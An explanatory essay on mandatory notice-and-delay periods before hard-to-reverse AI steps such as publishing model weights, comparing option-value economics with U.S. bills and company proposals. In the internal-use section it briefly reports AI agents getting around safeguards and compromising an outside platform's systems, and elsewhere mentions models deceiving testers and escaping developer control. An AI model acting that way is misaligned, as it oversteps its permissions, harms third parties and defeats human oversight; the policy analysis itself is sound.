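# Notice and delay periods before irreversible steps in AI development

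## What a notice and delay rule is, and which AI steps are hard to reverse

A notice and delay rule requires an AI developer to announce a step that is hard to undo, then wait a set time before taking it. Suppose a company plans to publish a new AI model as a file that anyone can download. Under a 30-day rule, it must notify a government office at least 30 days before publishing. During that time it may keep testing the model and preparing the launch, but it must keep the file on its own computers. Officials can use the time to examine the model, warn hospitals or banks that it might endanger, or forbid publication if the law gives them that power. If they don't forbid it, the company may publish when the 30 days end.

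A notice and delay rule is lighter than licensing, since no official has to certify that a model is safe before its release. But the delay only wastes time if nobody can act during it, or nobody does. Whether it gives outsiders a real chance to object or intervene, and whether that chance justifies the wait, depends partly on the step. A month's warning is of little use if the developer could quickly reverse the step, but it may be very valuable if nobody can reverse it at all.

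### Models, weights and agents

The AI models discussed here are programs whose behaviour comes from learned numbers rather than from rules a programmer wrote. These numbers, called model weights, capture what the model has learned (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). Training is the computation that sets them. It usually starts with predicting the next "token", a word or part of a word (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, *Frontier AI Regulation*, 2023). The model guesses, and the computer adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. After weeks or months of this on an enormous body of text, the model can translate, summarise and write code without having been programmed for any of those tasks. Developers learn what a new model can do largely by trying it out. *Frontier AI Regulation* counts dangerous abilities that appear unexpectedly among the main reasons to regulate frontier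 models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

Training a model produces a file of weights. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further so that it behaves differently. A developer can keep the file and let customers send requests to its servers, which is called a hosted release, or publish the file, which is called an open-weight release. Companies often call open-weight releases "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) prefer "open-weight" in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* because most of these developers don't publish their training data and code.

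An agent is a model that uses tools to work through many steps on its own. It might read a web page, run some code, look at the result, send an email and then decide what to do next.

### The parts of the rule

A working rule needs more detail than the 30-day example. It has to specify what triggers it, whom the developer must notify and what the notice must include, how long the wait lasts, what can extend it, who may object and on what grounds, and the default outcome if the wait ends and nobody has acted.

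Two U.S. Senate bills settle these points differently. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in December 2024, and it never became law. Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* in July 2026. Belmore (2026) reported on October 1, in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, that a Republican objection had blocked Warner's AI safety bill.

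The Romney bill would have applied when a developer deployed a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, if the model was broadly capable or designed for fields such as biology or cyber operations. A developer knows the number of operations before training starts. The Warner bill would cover models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that somebody could modify to do so. That criterion is closer to what legislators care about, but a developer would have to test its model to find out whether the rule applied, and a new board would first have to develop the tests.

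The Warner and Romney bills both call for developers to hand over material that is much more useful to a reviewer than a name and a date. The Warner bill would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model itself, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. Operators of critical infrastructure could also try unreleased models against their own systems in a secure test facility. The Romney bill would have required developers to send a new Commerce Department office a written notice and the results of an evaluation that the office had designed.

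The Romney bill gave officials 90 days from when they accepted a developer's notice, not from when the developer sent it, so a dispute over incomplete papers could have lengthened the wait. A developer that lost could ask for a second review and appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, each with a further 90 days. Officials could prohibit deployment only over chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security, not over concerns such as fraud or children's safety.

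No clause in the Warner bill's section on testing lets the NSA stop a release, so by default the developer gives the agency access, waits out the 21 days and goes ahead. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal law, is more explicit. Developers would have to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline set in law, the developer could deploy without penalty.

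### Neighbouring rules

Under an approval rule, also called licensing, the default is reversed, and the step stays barred until an authority approves it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a version built into hardware, in which chips encrypt the weights during training and an oversight body holds the key. The two kinds of rule differ most when the authority is slow. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the OpenAI proposal, observes that the proposal's evaluation requirement is only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows. An understaffed CAISI would let models through unexamined, but if it had licensing power, it would hold up every release in the country.

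A notice rule can give officials the power to block a step, as long as they have to act to block it. Khan contrasts OpenAI's plan with one that Anthropic published eight days later, which would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail its tests.

In a voluntary staged release, the developer gives a model to a few users first and then to more, and decides how long to wait between stages. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats the staged release of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as the standard example of using time this way. Outsiders may learn as much during a voluntary interval as during a compulsory one, but the developer can shorten a voluntary interval when a competitor gets close. Governments can also run voluntary schemes. King & Spalding's note *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* contrasts the Warner bill's mandatory 21 days with the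 voluntary framework that the White House set up under Executive Order 14409.

Most American state law on frontier models relies on reporting. The California, New York and Illinois statutes focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model, according to A&O Shearman's *California adopts landmark AI law*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the same timing in a draft federal act. Neither requires a delay between the report and the release. A report on the day of release can still help if the developer is able to withdraw the model afterwards, but if the developer has published the weights, readers of the report can do little more than prepare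 for the consequences.

A general moratorium stops a whole class of steps for everyone, until a date or until some condition is met. The lawmakers behind the three state laws came close to proposing one in 2026, when they called on the leading companies to pace development under independent verification until safety research catches up (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*). A notice rule instead delays one step by one developer, for a period that starts when that developer announces the step.

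### Five steps, and what anyone can undo

The times in this table are rough, and they assume that whoever has the power to reverse a step wants to use it.

| Step | What someone can undo, and how fast | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | The developer can stop the computation in minutes and delete the weights | The spending, what staff have learned, and any theft of the weights |
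| Internal use | The developer can cut off access in minutes; checking the work the model did may take weeks | Research gains, and harm to systems outside the company |
| Hosted release | The developer, or a government with legal power over it, can end access within hours or days | Answers that users already hold, and rival models trained on them |
| Deployment of an agent | The developer or customer can stop the agent in minutes; reversing its actions often needs a third party, such as a bank | Messages that people have read, leaked data, some payments |
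| Open-weight release | The developer can remove its own download page in minutes | Every copy already made, and every altered version |

Stopping a training run is expensive but simple. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training and build in a means of shutdown, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A notice rule is difficult to apply before training because there is no model to examine yet. A developer can announce how much computing power it will use and what precautions it plans, but it must mostly guess what the training will produce. Once the run ends, the model exists as a file, and if someone steals a copy, the model has in effect been released without notice.

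Internal use is the step that outsiders see least. The Romney bill defined deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so a company could have used a model on its own premises indefinitely without giving notice. Encrypting the weights would not help much either, since *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* concedes that this does not prevent misuse by the laboratory that trained the model. California goes a little further. According to A&O Shearman, a developer's published framework must cover its review process before extensive internal use. An internal model is easy to switch off, but its contribution is harder to remove because it may already have written part of the code that trains its successor. The effects can also reach outside the company. In 2026, OpenAI agents got around safeguards and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI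 models. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener cited the incident in calling for the pact.

A hosted release is far easier to take back than published weights. Anthropic, for example, withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. While a hosted model is up, the developer can also watch for misuse, close accounts and tighten filters. Commey's mathematical model of release decisions includes a one-time penalty for publishing weights, because nobody can recall the copies, and its baseline sets that penalty at zero for hosted access. Zero is probably too low, since Commey acknowledges that an intruder might compromise the provider and that a determined adversary can get a substitute in several ways, including distillation (training another model on a hosted model's answers). Ending access would not remove a substitute that already exists.

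Stopping an AI agent doesn't undo what it has already done. An engineer can restore the agent's memory and settings from a saved copy, but this doesn't reverse its effects on the outside world. If the agent has written to someone else's system, recovery may need what *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls compensating transactions, such as a refund to cancel a payment. Some effects have no such remedy, and the paper recommends identifying the actions that cause them before switching on a new version of the agent. *Always-On Agents* (2026) explains that restoring an agent to an earlier state can even make things worse, because the agent may repeat requests it has already made, and so send a payment twice or restore a permission that someone had revoked. Only 27 of the 435 works in that survey described any rollback mechanism. An agent's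 reversibility therefore depends more on what its owner has connected it to than on the agent itself. For example, an agent that drafts documents for a person to check is much easier to reverse than one with access to a company's bank account.

Open-weight release is clearly irreversible. As Tse and colleagues point out, a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. The developer also loses the ability to monitor how the model is used, and the filters on its servers don't apply to copies run elsewhere. The model is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but others can remove that training by fine-tuning and then share the altered version. If the developer later finds a flaw and publishes a repair, it works only for those who choose to install it. The copies can't be retrieved, but the largest models need costly hardware and skilled staff to run,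 which limits who can use them. Tse and colleagues therefore expect well-resourced groups to account for most of the misuse at the frontier.

The Warner bill has this problem. It would give a provider that skipped the 21 days seven days to comply by withdrawing the model from commerce and giving the NSA access, and would fine it at least $100,000 a day if it didn't. A company with a hosted model could do both in an afternoon, but one that had published its weights could give the NSA access without being able to meaningfully withdraw the model.

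### When withdrawal is possible but costly

Copying a model's weights is technically irreversible because no one has the means to get all the copies back. Other steps become irreversible in practice, because the people who could reverse them would lose too much by doing so. Few users depend on a hosted model on its first day, but a year later, businesses have built products on it and tested them against its particular behavior, and the developer may have borrowed against the revenue. If a competitor has responded with a similar model, withdrawing the first one gives the competitor its customers and leaves much of the risk in place.

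Developers' retirement policies give some idea of how much losing a model disrupts customers. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) found that providers promise anything from no notice to six months before they shut down a generally available hosted model. Providers do not always keep these promises. Mistral gave customers three months' notice for one of its large models, although its policy called for six. OpenAI announced on October 14, 2026 that it would shut down a version of GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, which was also less notice than its policy stated. These are planned retirements of older models, so they are only indirect evidence about emergency shutdowns, and OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety reasons. Still, several providers think customers need months to prepare for losing a model, which is longer than the three weeks the Warner bill would give the government to prepare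 for a new one.

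## The case for a fixed waiting period

Supporters of a fixed waiting period want a developer to announce a step that is hard to undo, wait a few weeks, and then go ahead unless someone with authority acts. They can support this without thinking that most AI releases are dangerous. They argue that outsiders should be able to examine the model while the developer can still change course, because a few weeks of delay does fairly little harm, while a mistake with published weights is permanent.

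### Why keeping a choice open has value

The reasoning comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied permanent choices with uncertain consequences. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace each uncertain future benefit with its average and compare the totals make irreversible choices too often, even if they care only about average results.

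The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates this with a forest that a government could clear for farming. Keeping the forest is worth 320 if it turns out to contain something precious, such as useful genetic information, and 60 if it doesn't. Clearing it later is worth 140 in either case. To complete the example with invented figures, suppose the two outcomes are equally likely and clearing the forest today is worth 200.

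A government that must decide today will clear the forest, because clearing it is worth 200 and keeping it is worth 190 on average. A government that can wait for the biologists' report will keep the forest if the news is good and clear it if the news is bad, for an average of 230. Clearing today looked best only because the comparison left out the option of deciding later.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. Writing E for an average over everything that might turn out to be true,

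option value = E[max(keep, clear later)] − max(E[keep], E[clear later]).

The first term is the average result of choosing after learning the facts, and the second is the result of choosing based only on averages. In the forest example, the difference is 230 − 190 = 40. The difference is never negative, because someone who learns more can always ignore the new information and make the same choice they would have made without it.

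Waiting is not always right, however. If clearing the forest today were worth 240, the option would still be worth 40, but the government should clear the forest. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, found that an earlier critic had confused these two quantities, and they quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that an irreversible action may still be worth taking. The loss from irreversibility has to be weighed against the benefits of acting, and it can be small. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth.

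According to Fisher, waiting has value only if the person deciding learns something by waiting and remains free to act on it. An AI developer that holds back a model's weights for a month keeps the option of never publishing them, but the month is wasted if nobody examines the model or if the developer will publish the weights regardless of what the examiners find.

A developer could wait without a law requiring it, but it collects most of the revenue from an early release and bears only part of the harm from a bad one. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled the adoption of technologies such as generative AI when society learns about the risks over time. They found that adoption should be gradual, and that companies get the pace wrong when they don't bear the full social damage. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, compares the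 remedy to insurance, with society paying a premium to preserve the status quo while it learns more. A compulsory wait is one way to make developers pay that premium.

### A test for whether a wait pays

How large a premium is worth paying? A rough answer needs five quantities:

- p is the chance that the step is dangerous.
- d is the chance that outsiders discover this in time, if it is dangerous.
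- s is the chance that their discovery changes what happens.
- L is the harm that acting now prevents and acting later would not.
- c is the cost of the delay, including false alarms.

A wait prevents harm only if the step is dangerous, someone finds out before the period ends, and the finding makes a difference. The chance of all three is p × d × s. On average, then, the wait saves p × d × s × L, and it pays if

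**p × d × s × L > c.**

The figures below are invented. Think of L and c as millions of dollars.

| Case | p | d | s | L | Most that the delay may cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 15 |
| Every discovery changes the outcome | 0.05 | 0.6 | 1 | 1,000 | 30 |
| No discovery changes the outcome | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| The step is largely reversible | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 200 | 3 |

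In the starting case, a wait is worthwhile if it costs less than $15 million, even though the model has a 95% chance of being safe. The last row shows why the same month's delay might make sense for an open-weight release but not for a hosted one. Suppose that either release would eventually do $1 billion of harm if it went wrong. If the developer of the hosted model could prevent $800 million of that harm by withdrawing the model a week later, only the remaining $200 million counts towards L.

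The probability s covers more than the chance that an official forbids the release. A discovery also changes what happens if the developer adds a safeguard, a software company repairs the flaw that the model can exploit, or a hospital disconnects a vulnerable system, and none of these responses requires the power to block a release. Supporters of a wait that ends in automatic permission are assuming that such responses are common enough to keep s well above zero.

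A short wait also does better on this test than a long one. Each extra month probably raises d by less than the month before, because competent testers look first where they expect trouble. Suppose the first 30 days give d = 0.6 and another 30 days raise it to 0.7. With the other figures from the starting case, the first month is worth $15 million and the second $2.5 million. If each month costs $5 million, only the first is worth its cost.

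False alarms are the best reason for letting the developer go ahead by default. In the starting case, reviewers correctly identify a dangerous model in 3 releases out of 100. If they also flag a tenth of the safe models, they raise nine or ten false alarms along with the three correct ones. A false alarm that leads to a written recommendation may mean some meetings and a few days of extra testing for the developer, while one that leads to a ban could cost it a year's revenue. A rule with a weaker response gives up some s, but it may save more in c.

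### What the test leaves out

The test assumes that outsiders can learn about a danger while the developer waits. Sometimes they can learn only from real use, and *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that this can reverse the conclusion. In Gans's model, a regulator decides how widely society adopts AI in one period, then decides again for the next. Wider use in the first period makes people more likely to discover any hidden harm.

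An invented example shows how much the ability to withdraw a technology matters. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, causes damage of 5 in each period if it turns out to be harmful, and the regulator counts second-period results at 90% of their value. With no learning, adoption makes sense only if the chance of harm is below 20%. If the regulator can learn from use and then withdraw the technology, full adoption makes sense up to about 32%, because the regulator can respond to harm in the first period by preventing it in the second. If the regulator can't withdraw it, full adoption from the start makes sense only below about 12%. Gans's argument is therefore a serious objection to making developers wait before a hosted release, which can be withdrawn, but a much weaker objection to making them wait before publishing weights, which can't.

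Acemoglu and Lensman reach a more cautious conclusion partly because, in their model, people learn about the technology over time whether or not anyone uses it. Gans calls this "lab learning". Whether learning requires use is a factual question, as Fisher and Hanemann pointed out long before either paper. An oil company may have to drill a well to learn whether there is oil off California, but a biologist can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone cutting down the trees.

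AI has dangers of both kinds. Testers can check before release whether a model writes working attack code, but they can't easily observe what happens when millions of people rely on it for advice. For the second kind, d is close to zero however long the wait. Fisher and Hanemann add that a great deal depends on how much development it takes to produce the information. One exploratory well may be enough, and giving a model to a few hundred trusted users during the waiting period might serve a similar purpose.

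Delay can also do permanent harm. In the OECD's example, a government that waits for better climate science avoids spending money it can't recover but allows more warming that it can't reverse. Similarly, an AI model that would help engineers find security flaws or doctors choose treatments does no good until it is released. These losses belong in c, and some are as irreversible as those in L.

The test also doesn't account for people changing their behaviour because of the rule. A developer that expects outside scrutiny might test more carefully before it, which would lower p and make the rule more useful than calculated. It might also design its next model to fall just below the threshold. If reviewers find nothing, customers may trust the model more than a few weeks of testing justifies. Nobody knows p for a new kind of model, so the test is much better for comparing rules than for calculating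 the value of any one rule.

### OpenAI's deadline without a veto

The clearest proposal of this kind is OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026, which would make evaluation by CAISI mandatory but wouldn't give CAISI the power to block a model. Congress would set the deadline for the evaluation, and the blueprint doesn't suggest a number of days. CAISI would examine what the model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how much risk remains despite them. Separate thresholds would determine when a new version needed another evaluation, so that a developer wouldn't have to wait again for every small update.

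The developer would also have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how it responded to them. This requirement creates most of the plan's pressure. A company could still release a model after CAISI had warned that it helps people make biological weapons, but its customers and insurers would be able to read the warning. A jury might later see it too, since the blueprint would preserve liability for severe harms. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have had no recognised safety evaluation, so a developer that released a model after CAISI missed its deadline might lose government customers until the model had been evaluated.

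Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy closely, finds the arrangement hard to argue against. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* argues that an evaluation with a time limit barely slows a developer and gives it useful information. Mowshowitz also argues that if the result were alarming enough, the national security agencies and the White House would act whether or not the law required it, and the major laboratories would cooperate. Mowshowitz thinks this is also why the voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409 are less voluntary than they look. On this view, s is high for the most frightening discoveries, which also have the largest L. That is plausible for a model that can obviously shut down a power grid, but much less so for a disputed finding that a model sometimes deceives its testers, where the developer can point to other evidence and officials may disagree.

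Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, doubts the evaluation would have much force. Because CAISI couldn't withhold permission, Khan compares its role to that of a well-funded government red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) with a disclosure requirement. Khan considers this workable for most risks, but it is the weakest part of the plan for the worst ones, because disclosure doesn't prevent a release and a lawsuit can't undo a biological attack.

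The deadline makes this worse because the rule is weakest when the agency is busiest. In the test, an unfinished evaluation lowers d, but the developer still bears the cost of waiting. If CAISI finished only half of its evaluations in time and learned nothing from the others, d in the starting case would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, and the wait would be worth $7.5 million instead of $15 million.

Khan proposes either funding CAISI to match its workload or changing the default so that a missed deadline leads to a time-limited extension. The extension is a sensible compromise, because it would give an overloaded agency a second chance to find a danger and the developer would still know the longest it might have to wait. But it would also give the agency less reason to finish on time, so the law would need to limit the number of extensions.

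Money alone may not solve the capacity problem. According to Khan, a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, and running the tests is relatively cheap. The scarce resources are experts, whom AI companies can pay far more, and secure computers for classified work. Some of the dangers central to OpenAI's plan, including loss of human control and AI systems that improve themselves, also have no agreed methods of measurement, so more staff would not immediately raise d for those dangers.

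OpenAI accepts part of this objection. Its blueprint would make evaluation mandatory only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. That is some way off. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described the agency as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. The agency is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Closer ties to the White House might make action on an alarming result more likely, but they could also make evaluators more reluctant to report one about a company the administration favours.

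### Hassabis's 30 days

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a different reviewer, a new body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is a private body that supervises American brokers under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under the plan he describes in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, developers would at first share frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The new body would test the models for dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, and could look for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards.

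"Up to 30 days" sets a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model three days before release would apparently comply, though three days might be too short to find problems that are hard to detect. A legal waiting period would have to set a minimum.

Hassabis's plan answers some of Khan's worries about capacity. Industry would provide most of the money, enough to hire leading experts and pay for large-scale testing. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write them without the developers' help, so that companies couldn't train their models to pass them. But companies would be paying the body that tests them, a problem Khan also raises about private auditors. Hassabis's main protection against this is a board that includes independent experts and representatives of open-source AI.

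The voluntary stage was meant to be temporary. Once the tests had proved reliable, the plan would become an approval rule, and a frontier model would have to pass the tests before its developer could deploy it in the United States, whichever country it came from and whether its weights were open or closed. Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough. The early-access period also serves as a trial in which the examiners learn how good their tests are before anyone's release depends on them. This is a considerable advantage over licensing from the first day, when a government would be refusing permission based on untried tests.

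Hassabis wanted his proposed AI watchdog to start work before the end of 2026 (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). In September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

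The new body would set standards for testing models before release, but the companies haven't said what it could do to a member that ignored the results. Without government backing, enforcement would depend on what the three companies were willing to impose on one another and on whether developers outside the group chose to take part.

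## The case that delay needs a power to block

Critics worry that a waiting period without a veto would be like a standards body that its own members can ignore. If reviewers find a serious danger and the developer releases the model anyway, the wait has produced only a warning. A bank can use a warning to repair its software, but hospitals can't prepare for a new virus in three weeks, and no outsider can add safeguards to somebody else's model. For dangers like the last two, the developer may be the only one able to act, and it also has the most revenue to lose by acting.

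After Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be policing itself at all. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if Amodei's concern is sincere, a company in that position has a strong reason to read an ambiguous test result favourably.

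### What a power to block adds

The test in the previous section used s for the chance that a discovery changes what happens. It helps to split s in two. Let a be the chance that the developer and others respond adequately without compulsion, and let b be the chance that an authority blocks the step in time when they don't. Then

**s = a + (1 − a) × b.**

The figures below are invented. As before, p = 0.05, d = 0.6 and L = $1 billion. Where a power to block exists, b = 0.8.

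| Danger | a | Value of the wait without a power to block | Value with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cyber danger that others can repair | 0.5 | $15 million | $27 million |
| A biological danger that only the developer can prevent | 0.1 | $3 million | $24.6 million |

The power to block is worth $12 million in the first case and $21.6 million in the second, before subtracting the cost of wrongly blocking safe models. So the case for a veto is much stronger for some dangers than for others. A veto might also improve the evidence, because a developer that needs to satisfy a reviewer has a reason to test carefully and fix problems early. But the developer might become more guarded about what it shares.

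The value of b depends on who decides, how quickly, and what they have to prove. American proposals differ a great deal on all three.

### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes rules for developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The financial conditions would exclude universities and most start-ups.

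These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over an AI system, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a report on their overall risks at least every six months. When they released a model materially more capable or less protected than their earlier ones, they would publish a system card, which describes the model's abilities and test results. Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would need at least one independent evaluator with access to its most capable models and unredacted reports. The evaluator would publish its own view of the risks.

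The framework is more tentative about blocking than Khan's summary of it suggests. Anthropic offers legislators a menu, in which a government agency could act on any of four grounds:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models as deployed, even with their safeguards.

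The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from releasing more models until it corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Separate civil penalties for skipping evaluations or failing to report incidents would increase with repeated violations and with the developer's worldwide revenue, but the framework does not specify the amounts.

Legislators could add limits to prevent abuse. They might require the agency to sue instead of issuing orders itself, perhaps with a temporary restriction that ends if a court doesn't uphold it. They might also forbid the agency from relying on its own risk assessment, but then government testers who found a danger that the evaluator had missed couldn't act on it directly.

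The framework has no waiting period. A system card is due at release, and the fourth ground concerns models already deployed, so the agency would act too late to contain published weights.

### The leaked bill

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that Amodei's proposals would revive accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to protect its lead. On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and critics complained that it was too weak. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department could block a model only by petitioning a federal court. It would have to show that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than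 $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. When a court reviews an agency's order, it usually asks whether the agency acted reasonably. Here a judge would have to settle the technical dispute afresh, and Commerce would lose if the evidence were evenly balanced.

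The court would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public (c in the test). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't also require it to consider the harm from leaving the model available (L). A judge would hear about that danger anyway, because Commerce has to prove it, but the one-sided requirement could still change the outcome of a close case.

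Hashim also reports criticism of the evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits. The draft would override several state AI laws and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so it might make a dangerous model harder to block than it is today. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for a blocking authority beyond existing law and the bills then before Congress. Hashim does praise the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

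Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics in a statement quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argued that courts should apply a meaningful standard because halting a model is a substantial power that the government could abuse, but he agreed that the bar can't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and promised to revise the wording on state laws. By November 30, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

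Cimino compared the court procedure to emergency action on workplace safety. Mowshowitz rejects the comparison because workplace accidents don't threaten a permanent loss of control over the future. He adds that even workplace law lets officials get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer, so a requirement to go to court doesn't have to be slow. Whether the model stays available while the parties argue matters more. Mowshowitz wants the government to take it down first and argue afterwards. If officials are wrong to take it down, the developer loses some weeks of revenue, but the harm from wrongly leaving it up may be permanent.

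Anthropic has reason to fear abuse, since the government used export controls against its models in June. But Cimino also said that the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If so, the government would have to meet a demanding standard to act under the draft, but could still improvise with those other powers.

### The FRONTIER Act, step by step

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but the government can act first and defend its decision later. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It draws on a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The procedure has seven steps:

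1. **Report.** A developer publishes a transparency report, including its risk assessments, before or at the same time as it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. No wait follows.
2. **Verification.** The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, hire a verifier that the Commerce Department has licensed. The verifier reports at least every six months.
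3. **Referral.** A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary has no deadline for responding.
4. **Provisional order.** The Secretary may suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close. The order lapses after 45 days at most.
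5. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
6. **Final order.** This requires a written finding and lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.
7. **Court review.** The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The court can overturn it if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, but the order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

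Without a renewal, the two orders could stop a model for up to 135 days. At the hearing, the Secretary has the burden of proof, as Commerce would in court under the leaked bill, but the burden is much lighter, and the Secretary may choose the hearing officer. If the developer then goes to court, it must show that the final order is unlawful, and the judge doesn't decide the technical question from scratch. Except on constitutional claims, courts can't review a provisional order until there is a final one. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation could mean up to 10 years in prison.

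The tight timetable protects developers from a slow agency. If the developer uses its full 10 days and the Secretary then uses the full 30, only five days remain to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says this procedure would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so another department couldn't act on that ground if Commerce missed the deadline.

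Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Even if they don't, the Secretary can't issue an order unless the danger is "imminent", meaning "present or impending". Otherwise, the verifier recommends corrections and the developer has 14 days to explain its plans. The Act penalizes a developer for failing to answer, but not for answering that it will ignore the advice.

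OpenAI's blueprint includes a waiting period but no power to block. The FRONTIER Act provides that power but doesn't require a wait. Under the Act, a verifier with continuous access might notice a danger before release, but it doesn't have to assess each model by then. This may be good enough for a hosted model, but not for published weights. An order would bind the developer and anyone knowingly acting with it, including on fine-tuned versions of the model. It probably wouldn't bind an unconnected person who had already downloaded the weights. Adding the Warner bill's 21 days of access before release would largely fix this, because a provisional order could be issued in that time. The Romney bill combined a waiting period with a power to block in 2024.

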